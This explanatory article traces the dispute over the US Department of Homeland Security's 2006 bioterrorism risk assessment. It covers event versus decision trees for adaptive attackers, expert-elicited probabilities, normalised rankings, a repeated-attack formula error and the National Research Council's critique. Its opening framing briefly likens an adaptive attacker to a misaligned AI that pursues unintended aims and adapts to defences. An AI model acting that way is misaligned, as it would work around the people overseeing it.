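# The dispute over probabilistic risk assessment for terrorism, and what it implies for misaligned AI

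## What is probabilistic risk assessment, and why was it applied to terrorism?

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for estimating how much harm might come from something dangerous, such as a nuclear reactor or a chemical plant. Analysts list the scenarios in which things go wrong, give each one a probability and a consequence, and combine them into a measure of risk. Engineers developed the method for accidents, but in 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) applied it to deliberate attacks in its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment (BTRA). The BTRA treated terrorists' choices as chance events, with probabilities supplied by specialists. Two years later a committee of the National Research Council, through which the US national academies advise the government, told the department to stop using the assessment.

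Specialists in risk and decision analysis have since argued over whether assigning probabilities to an opponent's choices helps defenders. The same question arises for a misaligned AI model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend and would reject, because such a model might also take the defences into account when choosing its actions.

### Scenarios, likelihoods and consequences

The usual definition of risk in this field comes from *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981) by Kaplan and Garrick, two consultants who had worked on nuclear safety. They held that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely that is, and what the consequences would be. The answers for each scenario form a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), where sᵢ is the scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage it does. The risk is the whole set of triplets.

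The best-known example at the time was the Reactor Safety Study, often called the Rasmussen Report, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Severe reactor accidents are too rare for analysts to calculate their rate by counting them. But pumps, valves and pipes fail much more often, so analysts could break a severe accident into a sequence of ordinary failures, estimate the probability of each from experience, and multiply the probabilities.

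Critics of the reactor study objected that any list of scenarios is finite, and that the accident to worry about is the one nobody has thought of. Kaplan and Garrick conceded that the list can never be complete, but pointed out that an analysis of any alternative to reactors would have the same gap. They proposed adding a line to the table for all "other" scenarios, with a probability estimated partly from the fact that no such accident had happened yet. This seems reasonable for pipes and valves, but it is much less reassuring for terrorism, where a person is looking for a method of attack that the defenders have missed.

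### The same attack as an event tree and as a decision tree

An event tree is a branching diagram in which every step, including a person's choice, is a chance event with a probability. In an invented example, analysts expect one act of sabotage next year, against either a depot or a ferry terminal. Specialists judge that the saboteur will pick the depot with probability 0.7 and the terminal with probability 0.3. An attempt on the depot has a 0.2 chance of success, and a successful one would cost $100 million. An attempt on the terminal has a 0.5 chance of success, and a successful one would cost $400 million. Failed attempts cost nothing.

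The tree has four paths. To get the probability of a path, the analyst multiplies the probabilities along it.

| Path | Probability | Loss ($ million) | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot, attack succeeds | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 100 | 14 |
| Depot, attack fails | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0 | 0 |
| Terminal, attack succeeds | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 400 | 60 |
| Terminal, attack fails | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 0 | 0 |

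The probabilities add up to 1 and the last column adds up to 74, so the expected loss is $74 million, although the actual loss will be nothing, $100 million or $400 million. A saboteur with a 0.74 chance of doing $100 million of damage, and no chance of doing more, would produce the same expected loss. But in the table, the probability of losing at least $100 million is 0.29 and the probability of losing $400 million is 0.15. For the other saboteur, the figures are 0.74 and zero. Because the expected loss hides this difference, Kaplan and Garrick disliked the common saying that risk is probability *times* consequence and preferred to say probability *and* consequence. They wanted decision makers to see the whole curve, which gives the probability that the loss will reach each size.

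The first step can also be modelled as the saboteur's choice, using a decision tree. Some steps in a decision tree are decisions, where the analyst takes the branch that is best for whoever is choosing. Under the rule in the National Research Council's *Lexicon*, the glossary in the committee's report, the analyst takes expected values at the chance steps and maximises (or minimises) at the decisions. Suppose the saboteur wants to do as much damage as possible and knows the figures above. The expected loss is 0.2 × $100 million = $20 million if he attacks the depot and 0.5 × $400 million = $200 million if he attacks the terminal, so he attacks the terminal. The calculation no longer uses the specialists' estimates of 0.7 and 0.3.

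The difference matters most when deciding how to spend money. Guards at the depot might cut the chance of a successful attack from 0.2 to 0.05. In the event tree, the depot's share of the expected loss then falls from $14 million to $3.5 million, so the guards appear to be worth $10.5 million. In the decision tree, they are worth nothing, because the saboteur would not have attacked the depot anyway. But to draw the decision tree, the analyst has to guess what the saboteur wants and knows. A saboteur with a grudge against the depot's owner might attack it regardless of the expected losses.

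The two diagrams are closely related. The National Research Council's glossary describes an event tree as essentially a decision tree with the decisions removed or replaced by chance events, and the committee noted that a game-theoretic calculation might put a probability of 0 or 1 on an adversary's action. An analyst who is sure the attacker will choose the terminal can write 0 and 1 on the first two branches of the event tree and again get $200 million. The two sides disagree about whether the numbers on the attacker's branches should come from specialists' judgement or from a calculation of what would serve the attacker best.

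### Two meanings of probability

The meaning of "the saboteur will pick the depot with probability 0.7" depends on how probability is defined. Some statisticians use the word only for long-run frequencies, such as the share of heads in 10,000 coin tosses, but a saboteur who acts once has no long-run frequency. Others use it for a degree of belief, which a person can hold about a single event. Kaplan and Garrick kept both ideas, calling the first "frequency" and the second "probability".

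They also explained how to express a degree of belief as a number, using the example of drawing from a well-mixed basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. Someone who gives a horse a 0.632 probability of winning is exactly as confident of that as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower. When there is too little data for statistics, they wrote, "there is nothing else one can do but use probability". This is still about the best short argument for applying the method to terrorism.

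But they set a strict standard for such numbers. Following the physicist E. T. Jaynes, they held that two rational people with the same evidence must arrive at the same probability. Terrorism specialists seldom have the same evidence, and when they do, they may weigh it differently.

A related distinction is between variability and lack of knowledge. Suppose an engineer has a pump that is either sound, failing once in 1,000 starts, or faulty, failing once in 100, and she thinks the two are equally likely. Her probability of a failure at the next start is 0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0055. The pump then starts 100 times without failing. The probability of this is 0.90 for a sound pump and 0.37 for a faulty one. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, her probability that the pump is sound rises to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.37), or about 0.71. Her probability of a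 failure at the next start drops to about 0.0036.

The engineer doesn't know which pump she owns. Risk analysts call this lack of knowledge "epistemic" uncertainty, and observing more starts will reduce it. Even if she knew the pump was sound, she could not tell which start would be the one in 1,000 that fails. Analysts call this variability "aleatory" uncertainty, and it remains however many starts she observes.

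The National Research Council's glossary lists the probability that a terrorist will use a particular biological agent as an example of lack of knowledge. The same applies to the saboteur, who may have already decided what to do, leaving only the analyst uncertain. But the analyst has no record like the 100 earlier starts to learn from.

Both sides of the dispute accepted that probabilities can express degrees of belief. The committee wrote in the same glossary that, for policy and decision making, all uncertainty, including subjective uncertainty, must eventually be encoded into probabilities. It objected to how the department had obtained and used probabilities for the decisions of an intelligent adversary, which is an opponent who observes defences, gathers information and chooses actions to serve its own goals.

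### Why the department turned to the method

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government had to decide how to spend large sums on countering threats with almost no track record. In its chapter *The Critical Contribution of Risk Analysis to Risk Management*, the National Research Council's committee described those attacks as the first anywhere with such a concentration of victims and insured damage. Modelling firms had begun producing catastrophe models for natural hazards in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and their first terrorism models appeared in 2002. Some records of past attacks were public, but the committee warned that they might not reflect terrorist groups' current plans.

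President George W. Bush ordered regular assessments of the biological threat on 28 April 2004, in Homeland Security Presidential Directive 10 (HSPD-10). The public version of the directive, the White House's *Biodefense for the 21st Century* (2004), calls for a "continuous, formal process" of assessments to guide investment in biodefence research, development, planning and preparedness. It also calls for a periodic high-level review to identify gaps in the country's defences and recommend how to shift money between programmes. The directive made the Department of Homeland Security responsible for both. The public text does not set an interval for the assessments, although *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) describes them as biennial. Its passage on assessments does not prescribe a method either.

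The department took its method from the nuclear regulators. According to the committee's chapter *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006*, the department cited two Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports on PRA as its basic references, and the committee traced both back to the Rasmussen Report. The method was attractive because reactor analysts had made progress by dividing into steps a disaster that had no useful record. It was also practical, because officials elsewhere in government had told the department that they expected biological agents in groups ranked by risk, and PRA gives each agent a number by which to rank it. The 2006 assessment ranked 28 agents.

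The analogy between attacks and reactor accidents is weakest at the individual steps. A reactor analyst can look up how often a type of valve sticks, but many of the steps towards an attack are decisions, and most of those decisions have no comparable record.

In the wider practice of terrorism risk analysis, the calculation often takes the form of a short formula:

Risk = P(A) × P(S|A) × C

P(A) is the probability of an attack, P(S|A) is the probability that an attempted attack succeeds, and C is the loss if it succeeds. Practitioners call these three factors threat, vulnerability and consequence. For the ferry terminal above, the formula gives 0.3 × 0.5 × 400 = 60, the same figure as in the table. The formula is the "times" version of risk that Kaplan and Garrick had warned against, and critics later raised separate objections to using it to guide spending.

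An analyst comparing defences against a natural hazard can estimate P(A) once and hold it fixed. The National Research Council gave the example of earthquakes, whose probability does not change when owners put up stronger buildings. But a defence against terrorists may change the probability of the attack it is meant to stop. The committee thought that the very public American preparations against smallpox had probably altered terrorists' thinking about that disease. If so, P(A) depends partly on what the defender does, and an analyst who holds it fixed may compare defences incorrectly.

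### Who the disputants were

The department requested and funded the outside review. The National Research Council convened the committee in August 2006, and the committee's report lists thirteen members (National Research Council, 2008). Gregory Parnell, a decision analyst at the US Military Academy, was the chair. Two members, Gerald Brown of the Naval Postgraduate School and L. Anthony Cox, Jr., who ran the consultancy Cox Associates, became prominent critics of PRA for terrorism.

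Some of the critics were proposing their own methods as replacements for the one under review, though this does not count against their arguments. In appendices to the report, Parnell described bioterrorism risk analysis with decision trees, and Brown and two colleagues described choosing defences by optimisation against an attacker who responds to them.

The department joined the argument early. Its science directorate received a draft of the report in January 2008 for a security check. According to DHS (2008), the directorate also wrote a technical review of the contents. The attachments DHS collected for that review include a summary by Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt of a poll of risk and decision analysts. The two later joined Steven Bennett of the department and others in defending the use of PRA for terrorism in print. Von Winterfeldt, of the University of Southern California,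 had also sat on a panel that reviewed the assessment for the department in 2005, and the committee thanked him for contributing to its own meetings.

The National Research Council appointed B. John Garrick, who co-wrote the 1981 definition, to oversee the independent review of the committee's report before publication. His job was to make sure that the committee had considered the reviewers' comments, so we can't infer from his name in the report which side he took.

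## How did the 2006 bioterrorism assessment turn attackers' choices into probabilities?

The BTRA was an event tree like the one for the saboteur, but with 17 steps instead of two. Each path through the tree was a scenario, which began when a group started working towards an attack and ended with the attack either being detected or going undetected. Battelle, the research contractor that ran the calculation, explained it to the National Research Council's committee in August 2006, and DHS later attached the slides to its technical review.

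### The steps in order

The National Research Council separated the steps that the attacker decides from those that depend on detection or on the authorities stopping the attempt. The attacker decides 12 of the 17 steps.

| Phase | Attacker's choices | Chance or the defender's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | How often to start an attempt; which target; which agent; how to release it | None |
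| Acquisition | How to obtain the agent | Whether the attempt fails or the authorities stop it |
| Production | Five choices about making the agent | Whether the authorities stop it |
| Transport and storage | One choice | Whether the authorities stop it |
| Attack | Whether to attack more than once | Whether the authorities stop it |
| Response | None | Whether anyone detects the attack |

Battelle treated all 17 as chance events. For the first, it sorted attackers into four types (international organisations, state-supported groups, domestic groups, and individuals or small groups) and used historical data and intelligence to estimate the rate at which each type would start attempts. In *Review of BTRA Modeling* (2008), the operations researcher Alan Washburn, an outside reviewer for the committee, explained how such rates become probabilities. If the four types start 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and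 0.04 attempts a year, together they start 0.1 a year, or one every ten years on average. If attempts occur independently and at a steady rate, the probability that the next one comes from the first type is 0.01 / 0.1 = 0.1.

The group next selects one of eight categories of target and then one of 28 agents. Battelle acknowledged that a real group might choose the agent first. It ruled out combinations of target and agent that it considered inconceivable, but it kept poor choices in the tree and gave them a high probability of failure. In the saboteur example's decision tree, by contrast, a well-informed attacker never takes an inferior branch.

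An attempt has to get past four points at which the authorities might stop it. If the chance of getting past each were 0.8, the chance of getting past all four would be 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. A group that succeeds may attack again. To allow for extra vigilance during later attacks, the analysts multiplied the chance of evading the authorities by 0.9 at each of three points, which lowers the chance of another success by about 27%. The tree therefore included one reaction by the defenders, but only as a fixed number.

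### How large the tree was

Multiplying the number of branches at all 17 steps gives slightly more than one billion paths. Dividing by the 28 agents, which Battelle analysed separately, gives 35.8 million paths per agent, which matches the "more than 35 million scenarios" in its slides. Only one in 16 of these paths gets past all four points where the authorities could stop the attempt, which leaves 2.2 million. About 870,000 of those have a probability above zero, and Battelle needed to estimate casualties only for these.

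Other counts differ, but the method is the same in each. The committee found that the largest tree in the department's 2006 report had 192,928 scenarios and that another had 1,184. *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010) counts 16 events and 74 branches, whereas the committee's list of 17 steps has 82 branches in total.

The probability of a branch depends on only some of the earlier steps, so nobody had to judge 35 million scenarios one at a time. The choice of target, for example, depends only on the type of group, so four types of group and eight targets require 32 probabilities. Even so, Battelle used more than 3,000 probability distributions.

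### Getting numbers from the experts

The probabilities came from expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probability estimates from specialists. The department told the committee that a panel of 12 senior intelligence analysts had supplied the intelligence inputs. The committee concluded from the documentation that most of the experts in the 2006 round worked for Battelle.

Battelle first planned to treat the group's choice as a chain of yes-or-no decisions. Experts would estimate the probability that the group chooses option A, then the probability that it chooses B if it does not choose A, and so on. The experts found it hard to think conditionally, so Battelle let them divide the probability among all the options at once.

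Battelle's slides include an example from a tool it was preparing for the 2008 assessment. An expert only has to compare four ways of carrying out one step. She thinks A is the most likely, and that B is 25% less likely than A, C 50% less and D 75% less. If A gets a weight of 1, the others get 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The weights add up to 2.5, and dividing each by 2.5 gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

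For the 2006 calculation, Battelle converted such answers back into a chain of two-way splits:

- A, rather than anything else: 0.4.
- B, if not A: 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5.
- C, if neither A nor B: 0.2 / 0.3 = 0.67.
- D takes whatever is left.

Experts would have had to give these numbers to answer the original questions. People struggled with those questions because few experts who think of B as "a bit less likely than A" would also think of it as having a 50% chance once A is ruled out.

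The conversion was useful because Battelle didn't want to treat 0.4 as exact. It replaced the probability at each split with a beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 whose centre and width the analyst can set. The computer then drew a value for each split. If the three draws were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7, the probabilities for that run would be:

- A: 0.5
- B: 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2
- C: 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21
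- D: 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.09

They add up to 1, as they must, whatever the draws. Over many runs they average 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

The width of each curve was supposed to show how unsure the expert was, but DHS acknowledged that the experts rarely gave enough information to set it. When they didn't, the analysts by default made the curve as wide as they could while keeping a single peak. This errs towards showing too much uncertainty, which is probably the safer direction, but much of the uncertainty in the results therefore came from the analysts' rule rather than from the experts. DHS later described the resulting error bars as "instrumental" in deciding which agents really differed in risk.

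### The formula for selecting an agent

For the choice of agent, Battelle combined two ratings. Intelligence experts made a coarse ranking of how likely attackers were to select each agent, based mainly on familiarity. Battelle then scored the agents on how easy they were to acquire, how lethal they were and how stable. The formula was:

Selection score = (expert rating)^0.6 × (characteristics score)^0.4

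Doubling an agent's expert rating multiplies its selection score by 2^0.6, or about 1.52, while doubling its characteristics score multiplies the selection score by 2^0.4, or about 1.32. The expert rating therefore counts for more, but a large enough difference in characteristics can outweigh it. The table applies the formula to three imaginary agents, both with Battelle's exponents and with exponents of 0.8 and 0.2. The scores in the last two columns are rescaled to add up to 1.

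| Agent | Expert rating | Characteristics score | Probability with 0.6 and 0.4 | Probability with 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Y | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Z | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

The experts ranked X first and Z last. Battelle's exponents, 0.6 and 0.4, reverse that order, while the other pair of exponents gives the same order as the experts. Battelle's slides present 0.6 and 0.4 without deriving them, so in a close case the ranking could depend on a choice that nobody had justified.

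The BTRA partly accounted for attackers preferring more harmful agents, because lethality was part of the characteristics score. But the formula did not use the casualty estimates from the rest of the model. A new treatment that saved most of an agent's victims would lower the estimated deaths without changing the agent's selection score, unless someone revised the ratings by hand.

The experts also gave each agent only one rating, whereas the tree required a probability for each agent in 32 situations (four types of group and eight categories of target), or 896 in all. According to Washburn, the analysts filled these in by scaling. In each situation, they gave impossible agents a probability of zero and divided the probability among the other agents in proportion to their ratings. This can change an agent's overall probability. Suppose X, Y and Z have probabilities of 0.30, 0.34 and 0.36,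 but Y is impossible against one kind of target, which attracts half of all attempts. Against that target, X rises to 0.45 and Z to 0.55. Over all attempts, Y's probability is only 0.17, even if the expert meant 0.34 as the overall chance of an attacker selecting Y.

### Five hundred versions of the tree

Battelle had to carry the uncertainty in more than 3,000 distributions through to the results, so it used Latin hypercube sampling. To draw 500 values from a distribution, the computer divides it into 500 equally likely slices and takes one value from each. It does this for every distribution and then combines the values at random. This spreads the values across each distribution, whereas 500 ordinary random draws might include few from the extremes.

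Each of the 500 combinations gives an event tree with a single number on every branch. The computer calculates each tree's expected deaths in the same way as the expected loss in the saboteur example. The death estimates for each scenario came from separate casualty models, to which 11 of the 17 steps were relevant. For one agent, Battelle needed nearly 140,000 distributions of consequences.

The committee reported that, once an attacker has chosen an agent, a typical scenario might have a probability of around one in ten billion and kill tens of thousands of people. A scenario that killed 20,000 people would add only 0.000002 to the expected number of deaths.

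The analysts first ran each agent's tree as if the attacker had certainly selected that agent, then multiplied the expected deaths by the probability of selection to get the agent's risk. An error of a factor of two in either number therefore changes the risk estimate by a factor of two. According to the National Research Council, the three agents most likely to be selected accounted for 80% of the total selection probability.

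The 500 trees produced 500 values of expected deaths for each agent. The department's main chart showed the mean of these values, with the 5th and 95th percentiles as error bars. Washburn pointed out that these bars reflect only the experts' (or the analysts') uncertainty about the branch probabilities. They leave out the variation in how an attack might turn out, which Kaplan and Garrick had wanted decision makers to see. Battelle's method could also produce the curves that show this variation, but Battelle told the committee that the 2006 study had focused on ranking the agents.

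### Dividing by the total

Before reporting the results, the analysts normalised them. They added up the mean risks of all 28 agents and divided every figure by the total, so that the means summed to 1. Suppose there are only three agents, with risks of 6, 3 and 1 expected deaths a year. The total is 10, and the normalised risks are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If all three risks double, the normalised risks stay the same. A reader who sees only the normalised risks can't tell whether the total is 10 expected deaths a year or 20.

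Normalised figures can also mislead when only one risk changes. If a new defence cuts the first agent's risk from 6 to 3, the total drops to 7 and the normalised risks become 0.43, 0.43 and 0.14. The second and third agents appear to have become more dangerous, although their actual risks haven't changed. Normalising preserves the ratios between agents, so it does no harm if someone only wants a ranking, but anyone deciding how much to spend needs the total.

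The 2006 calculation contained an error that shows how normalisation can hide a large mistake in absolute risk. Suppose that, after a successful first attack, each further attack succeeds with probability q and the series ends at the first failure. The expected number of successful attacks is 1 / (1 − q), but Battelle used 1 + q / (1 − q)². For agents that the attackers made inside the United States, q averaged 0.64, so Battelle's formula gave 5.9 attacks instead of 2.8. DHS accepted that the mistake had roughly doubled the absolute risks, but replied that it did not affect the published results because it applied equally to every agent.

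This is nearly right. The errors cancel exactly only if every agent has the same mix of domestic and foreign production, because for agents made abroad, q averaged 0.56 and the formula overstated the number of attacks by a factor of 1.71 instead of 2.14. In the extreme case, where one agent is always made at home and another always abroad, the ratio of their risks would be off by about 25%. That might matter for two agents close together in the ranking, but not for agents whose risks differ by a factor of ten.

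The department at first called its normalised figures "relative risk". In the week of the August 2006 briefing, Stephen Pollock, a member of the committee, persuaded Battelle's Nancy McMillan that normalised risk and relative risk were different. If the three agents' risks in a run are 15, 3 and 2, normalisation divides the first by the overall mean of 10 and gives 1.5, which makes no sense as a share. Pollock's relative risk divides it by that run's own total of 20 and gives 0.75. The department adopted his version for the 2008 assessment. It keeps every share below 1 but still does not show the total.

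## What did the National Research Council object to, and how did the department respond?

The National Research Council's committee was fairly positive about the BTRA's method in its interim report, written soon after Battelle's briefings in August 2006. But in its final report, published in September 2008, the committee told the department to stop basing decisions on the assessment until it had corrected the faults. The department replied that the committee had misunderstood much of what it was criticising.

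### How the verdict changed

The National Research Council's *Interim Report on Methodological Improvements* (2007) said that the department's use of PRA seemed mostly consistent with accepted practice in fields such as reactor safety, and encouraged the department to build on what it had. The department later summarized this verdict with a phrase it quoted from the report, calling the method "adequate but incomplete".

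The committee already had three concerns. It wanted the department to state what the assessment was for and who would use it. It thought event trees were a poor way to represent opponents who react to defences, and suggested adding decision trees and "red teams", groups of people who play the attacker. It also wanted officials to be able to test for themselves how a spending decision would change the risk. At the time, they had to ask an analyst to change the assumptions and then wait.

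DHS answered in February 2007. According to its slides, which it later published, the 2008 assessment would still use PRA because of the budget, the schedule and presidential directives. DHS agreed that it should consider alternatives in the longer term.

The committee finished its deliberations in May 2007. In the final report, the National Research Council wrote that the BTRA "should not be used as a basis for decision making" until the department had corrected the assessment's deficiencies. The committee applied this to both the 2006 assessment and the version proposed for 2008, and it wanted an independent panel to oversee the corrections. Its members still unanimously believed that the country needed an improved BTRA.

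The committee explained that it had written the interim report from briefings alone and had changed its mind after reading the full 2006 report and holding more meetings. DHS disputed this, citing security records that showed it had sent the full report to committee members Parnell and Brown and to the academies on 16 October 2006. DHS said this was at least three months before the interim report came out. It was counting to the publication date in 2007, but the committee says it issued the interim report electronically in November 2006. If so, the two members received the full report two to six weeks before the interim report was issued, when the interim report was probably almost finished.

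DHS had a stronger case when it said that the committee's main objection was not new. The committee had known since August 2006 that experts supplied the probabilities of attackers' choices, so it can't have learned this from the full report, although the report may have changed the committee's view of how much it mattered.

The department was also replying to a draft it had received in January 2008, and the committee changed several disputed passages before publication. The table compares the draft, as DHS quoted it, with the final text. The final wording in the first two rows comes from the chapter *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*.

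| Subject | Draft | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | The BTRA "does not consider intelligent adversaries" | The BTRA "does not properly model intelligent adversaries" |
| Parnell's decision-tree model | It "resolves all of the major deficiencies" | It "has the potential to resolve all of the major deficiencies" |
| Grounds for the verdict | Recommendations 2, 4, 10 and 11, together with errors and other weaknesses | The recommendations in general |

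The last change matters because DHS had organised its reply around those four recommendations. Even if DHS had refuted all four, the verdict would still have had the other grounds given in the committee's final report, including poor documentation and software that officials could not easily use.

The committee also judged that a revised BTRA could satisfy eight of the first twelve recommendations, including 4, 10 and 11. Two others, giving more emphasis to risk management and letting officials run the model quickly, would be extremely difficult to satisfy because the model was so complex. Recommendations 2 and 12, which both concern intelligent adversaries, would require new techniques. So of the four recommendations that DHS set out to rebut, only recommendation 2 required a different kind of model.

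### Recommendation 2: attack probabilities should come out of the analysis

The committee said that the probability of an adversary choosing an action "should be an output of analysis, not an input". It wanted analysts to describe what attackers want, know and can do, and then calculate what the attackers would choose. It proposed three models for this and, in recommendation 12, told the department to explore such models "in addition to using event trees".

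DHS replied that the experts' probabilities already took attackers' aims into account. It said intelligence analysts had discussed terrorists' objectives and decision-making before giving their estimates, and had considered the consequences terrorists might expect. DHS recalled that Pollock, a committee member, had defended this idea at a meeting on 10 February 2007, saying that an analyst could well combine all of these considerations into one probability.

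An expert can do this. In the saboteur example, suppose a specialist knows that the saboteur wants to cause as much damage as possible and that the ferry terminal is his better target. She gives the terminal a probability of 0.9 and the depot 0.1. Her estimate reflects an intelligent adversary, even though it enters the tree as a fixed number.

The difficulty comes when the defences change. Suppose new guards cut the chance of a successful attack on the terminal from 0.5 to 0.02. The expected loss from an attempt there falls from $200 million to $8 million, which is less than the $20 million for the depot. If the saboteur notices, he will attack the depot, and the expected loss will be $20 million. But the event tree still assigns a probability of 0.9 to an attack on the terminal, so it gives an expected loss of 0.9 × $8 million + 0.1 × $20 million = $9.2 million.

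When a defence changes, someone could ask the specialist for a new estimate, and she might get it right. DHS was therefore right to object to the draft's claim that the BTRA did not consider intelligent adversaries at all. The final wording, that the BTRA did not model them properly, is easier to justify, because the tree itself does not update the attacker's choice when a defence changes.

Little public evidence shows how carefully the experts weighed attackers' aims in 2006. DHS described the discussions, but the full report is classified. The committee's finding that most of the experts worked for Battelle fits poorly with DHS's emphasis on intelligence analysts. But in its final report, the committee kept the claim that the probabilities of terrorist decisions were independent of the potential consequences. That claim is too strong, because Battelle's public slides show that lethality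 was part of the formula for selecting an agent.

DHS also argued that the committee's alternatives assumed too much about attackers. Terrorists would not have the department's casualty models, it said, so analysts would need to know what terrorists *believed* an attack would do. The committee had left the sources of such data outside the scope of its report.

### Recommendation 4: the department should not normalise its results

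The committee objected that the department had divided every agent's risk by the total without giving the total. It didn't expect precise absolute figures, but it thought decision makers needed some sense of how large the probabilities and consequences were.

DHS replied that it had explained the procedure in its briefings and in the 2006 report. This doesn't answer the objection, because someone who knows the procedure still doesn't know the total.

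The department's better answer was that its customers had asked for relative figures. James Petro, who used the assessment at the White House Homeland Security Council, told the committee in August 2006 that relative rankings were useful to him. Jay Cohen, the department's under secretary for science and technology, said in February 2007 that the White House council and other parts of the department were interested in relative rather than absolute risk. But relative figures alone could not help these customers decide how much to spend.

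DHS called removing the normalisation a "push of a button" and said the normalisation was no reason to reject the whole assessment. DHS was right that it was easy to remove, but removing it would also have exposed the error in counting repeated attacks.

The department was also surprised that the committee opposed normalisation after Pollock had helped Battelle to improve it. In e-mails that the department published, Pollock agreed that Battelle's revised calculation was a more informative way of comparing agents. But when he described the department's choice to look at shares of the total, he added in brackets "whether advisable or not -- but that's another issue". He was helping Battelle to calculate the shares correctly, and had not agreed that the department should report only shares.

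DHS added that members visiting Battelle in October 2006 had called a chart of the new figures an appropriate representation of relative risk. Their comment does not conflict with the recommendation either, because a chart can show relative risk correctly without showing the total.

### Recommendation 10: the disease model was too complex for its data

Epidemiologists often divide a population into people who are susceptible to a disease, exposed to it, infected, or recovered. They then estimate how quickly people move from one group to the next. This is called an SEIR model, after the initials. Modellers can add more groups and more routes of infection, but every addition requires more data.

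The committee concluded that the department's SEIR model was more detailed than the data could support for any agent on its list. It recommended making the model as simple as existing knowledge allowed. A model that is too complex can give results that look precise even when its inputs are guesses.

DHS replied that the committee had reviewed the wrong model. According to DHS, the 2006 assessment used SEIR modelling for only the six contagious agents and a different medical model for the other 22. The committee had seen the correct model in August 2006. In February 2007, when Battelle was considering SEIR methods for every agent, the committee saw a separate presentation on ideas for 2008. DHS believed the committee had confused those ideas with the 2006 model.

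DHS traced part of the draft chapter to Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard professor who was not on the committee. He had attended most of the February presentation and sent his impressions to the committee's staff, cautioning that he had seen only an hour of the work. DHS printed passages from his e-mail beside similar passages from the draft.

Public documents partly support DHS. The department published slides from both presentations, and the February slides are about plans for 2008. A December 2008 article by Parnell and colleagues also suggests that some members remained confused. They wrote that existing data could not support the detail of the SEIR models for any pathogen on the list, not even the one that causes anthrax. According to DHS, the 2006 assessment had not used an SEIR model for anthrax. The mistake would have been easy to make, though, because one of Battelle's overview slides from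 August 2006 illustrates disease spread with an SEIR-type diagram.

Even if DHS was right about the 2006 model, the criticism still applied to the version proposed for 2008, which the committee's final verdict covered. In that version, the department was considering extending SEIR models to all its agents.

DHS also defended its data, saying that it had taken the disease figures from more than 2,800 articles and had experts across the government check them, and that the committee had mentioned none of this. Even that many articles may not provide good evidence for every figure a model needs. But the department had reason to complain that the draft chapter criticised SEIR modelling in general without showing which of the 2006 figures were unsupported. The draft also barely covered the other consequence models, which took up most of the computing time.

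### Recommendation 11: the assessment left out some losses

The 2006 version of the assessment estimated deaths, illnesses and direct economic costs, such as the cost of closing a contaminated building. The committee wanted the assessment to also cover harm to agriculture and the environment, as well as indirect economic losses, such as the business that other firms lose because the building is closed.

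Leaving out indirect costs can change a ranking. Suppose an attack with agent X would cost $50 million directly and $10 million indirectly, while an attack with agent Y would cost $40 million directly and $200 million indirectly. If the two attacks are equally likely, X ranks first on direct costs alone, but Y ranks first once indirect costs are included, with a total of $240 million against $60 million for X.

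DHS accepted the recommendation but denied that it was a reason to reject the 2006 results. The committee had pointed out the same gap in its interim report and had approved the department's plan to fill it. DHS said it had since finished the work for the 2008 assessment. It added that, as far as it knew, nobody had worked out how to quantify the social and psychological effects of bioterrorism, which the committee also wanted included.

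The department was right that leaving out indirect costs does not make an estimate of deaths wrong. Its complaint that the committee had gone beyond reviewing the method to criticize the scope was less convincing, because the department had instructed the committee to suggest improvements to the analysis of consequences, including the economic models.

### The alleged mathematical errors

In its final summary, the National Research Council wrote that mathematical and statistical mistakes had "corrupted results". DHS found only three passages in the draft that might describe such mistakes, and accepted one of them.

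According to the draft, Battelle had drawn a separate random probability for each branch at a split, so the probabilities might not add up to 1. DHS replied that Battelle used chains of two-way splits, which rule this out. Unless Battelle's software differed from its documentation, DHS was right. DHS said it had already explained this to Parnell and Brown in conference calls in the spring of 2007.

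The mistake that DHS acknowledged was in the formula for repeated attacks. The committee warned that the formula could be wrong by a factor of about ten. If each further attack has a 0.9 chance of success, the expected number of successful attacks is 10, but Battelle's formula gives 91. At the lower probabilities used in the actual assessment, the formula only roughly doubled the results. The committee's more basic objection to this part of the model was that one successful attack would change so much that the earlier assumptions would no longer apply.

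The remaining dispute was about Latin hypercube sampling, the method Battelle used to draw 500 sets of probabilities. The committee questioned whether its 5th and 95th percentiles were reliable. DHS cited a 1979 statistics paper showing that the method gives an unbiased estimate of a distribution. But DHS admitted that it had not checked whether 500 draws were enough to guarantee more accuracy than ordinary random sampling. Five hundred is not many for a problem with so many uncertain quantities. This leaves some doubt about the precision of the error bars but doesn't show that the results were wrong.

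The two sides also disagreed about whether Battelle needed distributions at all. Under recommendation 3, experts would give a single probability for each branch, because the committee had shown that the average result would be the same. Suppose the first step of an attempt is equally likely to have a success probability of 0.2 or 0.4, and the second has a success probability of 0.5. The chance of completing both steps is then either 0.1 or 0.2, with an average of 0.15. An analyst who uses the average of 0.3 for the first step also gets 0.15, but that result doesn't show that the chance could be 0.1 or 0.2.

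DHS agreed with the committee's mathematics but said single probabilities would greatly overstate its confidence in the results. This was a reasonable defence, although Battelle's default rule, rather than the experts, had set the widths of most of the probability distributions.

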